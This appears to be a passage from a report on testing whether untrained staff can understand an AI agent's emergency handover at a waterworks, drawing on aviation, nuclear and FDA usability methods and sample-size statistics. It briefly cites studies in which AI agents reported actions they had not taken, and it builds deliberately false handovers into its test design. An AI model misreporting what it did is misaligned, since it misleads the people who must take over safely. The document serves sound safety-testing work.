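The 30-second rule is the best of the rules that apply during an emergency. It sets a specific time limit, covers the quality of the help as well as its speed, and would have made the 53-minute hold a clear violation. But a company could comply by having a few well-informed people answer the phone, without adding any roadside crews to those it had in 2025.

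The immobilisation report comes closest to measuring a result. It would be much more useful if it covered every stop of more than two minutes in a traffic lane, no matter who or what ended the stop. Waymo's system evidently records such stops, since 1,593 of them have been counted.

None of these provisions limits how long it takes to clear the road after a responder first tries, which is the delay that matters to a patient. In San Francisco, that delay was apparently about 40 minutes for one ambulance. A remote helper who answered within 30 seconds but could not move the car would not have shortened it.

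## How to test whether a handover can be understood

Testing whether the caretaker would understand a handover is harder than timing how long a company takes to answer its emergency line. Designers who know the waterworks can't see its screen as a stranger would, so they have to show it to strangers and watch what happens. Aviation researchers, nuclear regulators and makers of medical devices have all developed methods that cover part of this problem.

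### Freezing the simulator

*Situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT)* (Endsley, 1988) introduced a test that researchers still use to measure situation awareness. A person operates a simulator until the researcher, without warning, freezes it and blanks the screens. The person then answers questions from memory about what the readings were, what they meant and what was about to happen. The researcher compares the answers with what the simulator recorded at that moment, then restarts it. At the waterworks, the questions might include whether water is flowing to the town's tank and how long the tank would last without it.

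A wrong answer counts as a failure, though numerical answers usually only have to be close. The method has no general pass mark, so it is better for comparing two displays than for deciding whether one is good enough.

Most studies that compared people's ratings of their own understanding with their actual answers about the situation found no significant correlation, perhaps because the ratings reflect confidence. A caretaker who has misread the screen may still feel sure of it, so ratings are easier to collect but may not show whether the person understood the handover.

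The freeze-and-ask test doesn't show whether a person can act on what they know. It also penalises people who don't remember a number but know where to look it up. A related method leaves the screens on and times the answers. Memory does matter for the caretaker, though, because the outlet valve is some way from the screen.

The wording of the questions matters more with a newcomer than with a pilot. A newcomer who hears "Is the outlet valve open?" learns that the outlet valve is important, which the screen should have made clear.

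### Testing a whole control room

The NRC, which regulates US nuclear power plants, uses a guide called NUREG-0711 to review new control rooms. Under the 2012 edition, designers should finish by testing the whole system, including screens, procedures and crew, in a realistic simulator.

Designers begin by choosing scenarios, which should include accidents, failed sensors and displays, problems that no procedure fully covers, and conditions that make mistakes likely, such as night work or a sudden rush of signals after a quiet spell. The NRC warns against choosing too many "textbook" accidents or scenarios that the crew will probably handle well. For each scenario, the designers write down the plant's starting condition, when each fault occurs, what people outside the control room will say on the telephone, and what ends the test.

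Licensed operators who had no part in the design then work through the scenarios in a simulator that reproduces the noise, lighting and delays of the real plant. A team independent of the designers runs the test.

The designers decide in advance which measures the design must pass, such as whether the crew completes a vital task in time. Other measures, such as workload, help explain the result. If a crew misses a pass mark, the designers have to resolve the problem before the design is accepted, and they generally check the solution with the same kind of test that exposed the problem. They also have to leave a margin, because performance may vary more in a real plant than in a test.

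The operators train until their performance stops improving from one trial to the next. This is right for people who will spend years in the control room, but it is a weakness when testing a handover to a non-specialist, because a screen that takes a month to learn could pass.

A full test of this kind is also too expensive for a small waterworks. Newer guidance, described in NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, focuses reviews on the features most important to safety. The owner of a waterworks could likewise start with the handovers that would cause the most harm if they failed. Idaho National Laboratory outlines how to test throughout the design process, when faults are presumably cheaper to fix.

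### Testing medical devices on their users

Medical devices are a closer match, because patients and bystanders often use them without training. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance in 2016 on how manufacturers should test these devices. The current edition, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), leaves the approach to testing largely unchanged, according to the consultancy Research Collective and Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026).

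The manufacturer first identifies the critical tasks, in which a mistake could cause serious harm. It then recruits at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients, and normally excludes its own employees. Participants get no training if real users will get none. They use the final design in realistic conditions, which may include dim light and several alarms at once. The testers don't help them or ask them to think aloud. Participants can telephone for help if real users could, but the helper must be outside the room and can't guide them through the task.

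Researchers record mistakes and near misses, then ask each participant about them and about anything the researchers couldn't observe, such as whether the person understood a warning. In tests of a defibrillator sold to the public, each participant gets only one session, and the caretaker should too, because a second attempt would be irrelevant to real use.

Under the FDA's approach, a device fails if people make errors that could cause serious harm and that a better design could prevent. The FDA sets no acceptable error rate. After a failure, the manufacturer has to find the cause, change the design and test it again. It can't rely on more training or a clearer manual without showing that they work.

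In one of the FDA's sample analyses, a user switches an alarm off permanently, believing that he has only paused it. The FDA suggests avoiding the word "silence", which has meant different things on different equipment. The caretaker's "Silence" button at the waterworks could cause the same mistake, so "Pause siren for 2 minutes" is probably a better label.

This method is good at finding design faults that many people run into, but it can easily miss rarer ones. Also, few medical devices generate their own account of an emergency, so the usual list of critical tasks may not include noticing that such an account is false.

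### A protocol for the waterworks

This proposed protocol is untested and borrows from all three methods. It uses two emergencies. In the first, the river is muddy and the caretaker should close the outlet valve. In the second, the agent has lost its connection and stopped receiving data, but the treated water is clean, so the caretaker should leave the outlet open and call the engineer. The second emergency is needed because a test with only the first would give full marks to people who would close the valve whatever the screen showed.

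Researchers assign each participant at random to one emergency and one display:

| Display | Muddy river | Lost connection |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm panel | Alarms sorted by priority, with a printed emergency card | The same panel and card |
| Accurate handover | The agent reports that the outlet is open, which is true | The agent's last message says the water is clean, which is true |
| Wrong handover | The agent reports that the outlet is closed, but the flow meter shows water passing | The agent's last message says the water is dirty, but the turbidity meter shows that it is clean |

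The alarm panel must be well designed, because almost any agent would look helpful beside a bad one. If the printed card works as well as the agent's handover, the owner should use the card. The test includes two wrong handovers because Joo and Kim's agents reported things they had not done. In both, a measurement on the same screen contradicts the agent, since without that evidence people could only guess that the handover was wrong.

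The participants should have no experience running a treatment plant and should resemble the people who might be on site at night, such as caretakers, cleaners and guards. If some of those people have poor eyesight or read English as a second language, some of the participants should too. Firefighters need a separate test because they would have different tasks.

Each participant starts with an ordinary job, such as copying maintenance records into a computer. After a random interval of 10 to 25 minutes, a siren sounds in the next room and the lights dim. The participant goes to the control screen and sees the display for 30 seconds. The handover message for the muddy river takes about 15 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, so the participant can read it twice.

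The researcher then blanks the screen, pauses the simulator and asks the three legibility questions: "What is happening?", "What will happen next?" and "How would you make it safe?" Participants answer in their own words. Two scorers, who don't know which display each participant saw, mark the answers against a key written beforehand.

The screen then comes back and the participant acts. The outlet valve is a real handwheel in another room, wired to the simulator. The telephone connects to someone playing the duty engineer from a script. Machinery noise continues, and a clock counts down to the deadline.

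Questions make people stop and think, which could improve what they do next. Half of the participants should therefore get no questions and keep the screen throughout. If this half performs worse, its results are the better guide to a real emergency.

For the muddy river, the scoring would be:

| Measure | What counts as success | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Correct state | Says that the water is getting dirty and the works can't correct it | Explains the result |
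| Correct prediction | Says that dirty water will reach the town's tank, and when, to within 5 minutes | Explains the result |
| Correct remedy | Says to close the outlet valve | Explains the result |
| Time to a safe state | The outlet flow is zero and the river pumps have stopped within 18 minutes of the alarm | Pass or fail |
| Harmful actions | None from a list fixed in advance, such as lowering the coagulant dose or opening filter 3 | Pass or fail |

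The limit is 18 minutes because dirty water reaches the tank in 20 minutes and the meter takes 2 to detect it. A harmful action is a failure even if the participant later corrects it, because correcting it might not be possible in a real plant.

A participant can pass without answering any of the questions correctly, because a caretaker who closes the right valve has protected the town. The answers still help designers decide what to fix. Someone who names the right valve but can't close it in time probably needs a better map or handwheel. Someone who closes it without knowing why has followed a clear instruction, but may not know what to do if the valve jams.

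The researchers also have to decide when to stop timing the takeover. Cao, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* and found that some ended the takeover time when the steering wheel had turned 0.25 degrees, and others at 10 degrees. At the waterworks, several minutes could pass between touching the handwheel and stopping the flow, and the tank is protected only once the flow stops.

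### How many people to test

The FDA bases its minimum of 15 test participants partly on an experiment by Faulkner, who had 60 people use a piece of software. Random groups of 15 found 97 percent of the known problems on average, and never less than 90 percent. Groups of five averaged 86 percent, but one found only 55 percent. The FDA cautions that no formula gives the right number of participants for a particular device, because people differ in how likely they are to run into a problem.

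Finding most of a screen's faults is different from showing that few people will fail. Suppose that a share *p* of all newcomers would fail the test. The chance that *n* of them, picked at random, all pass is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ *n*)

For 15 people this gives 1 − 0.819 = 0.181. A screen that 15 people used without a single failure could therefore still defeat about 18 percent of newcomers, or nearly one in five. To get the failure rate below 5 percent, the number of people has to be at least:

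*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4, so 59 people

| People tested, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If one of the 59 participants fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 8 percent. Getting the limit below 5 percent with one failure takes 93 participants. The researchers have to fix the number of participants in advance, because adding people until the result looks good makes the calculation invalid. The calculation also assumes that the participants are a fair sample of the people who might be on duty, so testing 59 engineering students would prove little about caretakers.

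Comparing two displays needs a different calculation. If a share *a* of people pass with one display and a share *b* with the other, the number needed for each display is roughly:

*n* = 7.85 × (*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)) ÷ (*a* − *b*)²

The 7.85 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If 90 percent of people would pass with the agent's handover and 70 percent with the alarm panel, the formula also gives 59 people for each display. If 80 percent would pass with the panel, the test would need 196 people for each display, and the owner might reasonably decide that such a small advantage isn't worth proving.

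Testing 59 people for each combination of emergency and display requires 354 people in total. Their 45-minute sessions would take about seven weeks on one simulator. It makes sense to start with 15 people for each combination, fix the faults those sessions reveal, and recruit the 354 for the final design. Few water companies could afford this for a single site, so the agent's supplier should probably test a standard screen once. Each owner would then check only the local details, such as the photograph of the valve.

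Even a perfect result with 59 people leaves room for one caretaker in 20 to fail. This is another reason for the automatic stop.

### Stress, consent and learning

Researchers can create stress with surprise, noise and a deadline, as long as participants agree beforehand to a session that may include a loud alarm and an unexpected task. Researchers don't have to say when the alarm will sound. They can't make participants believe that they are about to contaminate a town's water, and it would be wrong to try. People with heart conditions should not take part, and anyone should be able to stop without losing their payment. An ethics committee should approve the plan before researchers recruit anyone.

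Testing with wrong handovers involves deceiving participants, so the researchers should explain afterwards that the agent's message was deliberately false. Otherwise, a participant who believed it may go home thinking they made a foolish mistake.

Participants in a test will be less stressed than people in a real emergency. Measuring their heart rate and asking how tense they felt would show whether they were stressed at all. If they weren't, the results apply only to calm people, and the failure rate in a real emergency is likely to be higher. Paying a bonus for speed would add pressure, but it would also reward people for skipping the instructions.

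Some failures will come from the test itself, for example if a participant thinks the handwheel is only a prop. The FDA allows manufacturers to discount such failures after interviewing the participant. But if they discount many, the test was probably too artificial and they may need to run it again.

Only a participant's first emergency should count. In the car experiments, drivers took over about a second faster the second time, and someone who has already found the valve can't show whether a newcomer would find it. Researchers can run another emergency to measure learning, but should report it separately. Every retest needs new participants, so a small site would soon run out of staff who haven't seen the screen.

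### Language models as stand-in users

A language model can read a draft screen and answer the three legibility questions in seconds, so designers could use one to check early versions. If the model can't find the deadline, or gives two different answers about which valve to close, the wording is probably unclear, and the designers can fix it before recruiting people to test it.

A correct answer from the model is much weaker evidence. The model was trained on text about water treatment, processes every word on the screen, and doesn't have to cope with a siren or find a valve in the dark. If the agent's account is false, a model from the same family may accept it for the same reasons that the agent produced it. Telling the model to act like a frightened caretaker would change the style of its answers, but wouldn't necessarily lead it to make a frightened caretaker's mistakes.

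Designers can check how useful the model is by giving it screens people have already used. If it picks out the ones that confused people, it is worth using to choose between drafts. Its runs should never count towards the 15 or the 59, because running one model 59 times is more like asking one person 59 times than asking 59 people.

### Retesting after an update

A supplier may update an agent every few weeks, which is too often to repeat a test with 354 people. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing, gives two comparable examples from medical devices. If a manufacturer improves the software that detects lesions in the gut but leaves the user's side of the device alone, it needs only a short statement that nothing has changed for the user. A new study with users is needed when a manufacturer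 replaces an infusion pump's single-colour display with a touchscreen and new menus.

This rule doesn't fully fit an agent that writes its own messages, because a new model may phrase a handover differently, ask for help later or leave the plant in a different condition, even if the screen design hasn't changed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* is stricter about robots, holding that evidence about one configuration cannot be presumed valid after a material change.

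A workable compromise is to replay recorded emergencies through the updated agent and compare what the caretaker would see:

| What the replay shows | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The same screens, with as much time left to act | Nothing more |
| Different wording, order or timing | A test with 15 new people for each emergency affected |
| A different action for the caretaker, or a different control | The full test |

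An agent may respond differently each time, so one replay is not enough. The formula for people also works here, and replays are easy to run in large numbers. If 299 replays produce no wrong message, the rate of wrong messages is probably below 1 percent, at least for emergencies like the recorded ones.

Retesting is also much easier if engineers have written the caretaker's instructions in advance and the readings come straight from the sensors. The agent then controls only a line or two of the first screen, and most updates won't change what the caretaker sees.

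### Unannounced drills

A drill at the plant can show things a simulator can't, such as whether the caretaker would hear the alarm from the boiler house and whether the night key opens the control room. To keep drills realistic, the owner can tell staff to expect them during the year without giving dates.

At the waterworks, the caretaker could close the real valve. If the tank is full and the works stays closed for half an hour, the town uses 100 of the 1,200 cubic metres stored. An engineer should wait out of sight, ready to end the drill, and the owner should choose a night when the river is clear and the fire service doesn't need extra water. In a plant where stopping is dangerous, the drill should end when the caretaker reaches the control and says what they would do.

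Drills have drawbacks too. A caretaker who has been through several may take a real alarm for another drill and walk instead of run. Staff may also hide mistakes if they expect to be punished for them, so the results shouldn't affect anyone's pay. Drills also produce few results. A works that drills each of its four caretakers once a year will take almost 15 years to reach 59 trials, and only the first four will involve newcomers.

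The practice is good for the plant, even though it distorts the statistics. Drills are best for finding locked doors and wrong telephone numbers, and the simulator is best for testing the screen.

### Should a plant have to prove it can run without the agent?

The proposed test of running the plant for 72 hours without AI covers much more than the caretaker's first 18 minutes. The owner would record how long people take to stabilise the plant, how many errors they make without the AI, and what share of staff have taken part in a drill.

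The waterworks demonstration would have three parts. The caretaker closes the outlet in time, an engineer arrives before the tank runs low, and trained operators then run the works on its basic controllers for the rest of the 72 hours. Testing the parts separately is cheaper and shows which part is weak. A single exercise with the best operators already in the control room would not test the caretaker or the engineer's journey.

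Suppose that running the works without the agent takes two extra operators on each eight-hour shift. A three-day exercise then takes 18 operator shifts, or 144 hours of work. Four such exercises a year would take 576 hours, about a third of one full-time job. Most towns can afford this, though not every village can. The works may also use more chemicals or energy during the exercise, because control is poorer without the agent.

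A more serious objection is that the exercise could cause an accident, since operators who are out of practice would be dosing real drinking water. The owner can reduce the risk by choosing calm weather and setting limits at which the exercise stops. But operators who manage for 72 hours in calm weather may still not cope when a storm muddies the river, so they would also need to practise handling storms in a simulator.

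Some owners will object that nobody could run their plant without the agent, because it keeps the process closer to its limits than people can. The requirement would then keep the agent out until the owners had made the plant safe without it. That is a loss if the agent makes the plant cleaner or cheaper to run, but the requirement is still reasonable where a failure could harm people outside the plant, who had no say in the decision.

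The 72-hour figure is harder to defend as a general rule, because the period should depend on how long the agent could be out of action and how long the plant's safe state lasts. If a waterworks' supplier needs a week to repair the agent, the waterworks needs operators for longer than 72 hours.

One successful exercise also doesn't prove that a handover can be understood. By the same formula as before, it rules out only failure rates above 95 percent. A failed exercise is much more informative because it reveals a specific problem, such as a procedure that refers to a screen the agent has replaced. Owners should therefore have to report what went wrong and what they changed, as well as whether they passed.

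The best time to require the first demonstration is before the agent starts running the plant, while the operators still have recent practice. Their performance then provides a baseline for judging in later exercises whether they are getting slower. The approval should expire after a year or so, because the operators who earned it may have left and their replacements may never have seen the plant run without the agent.
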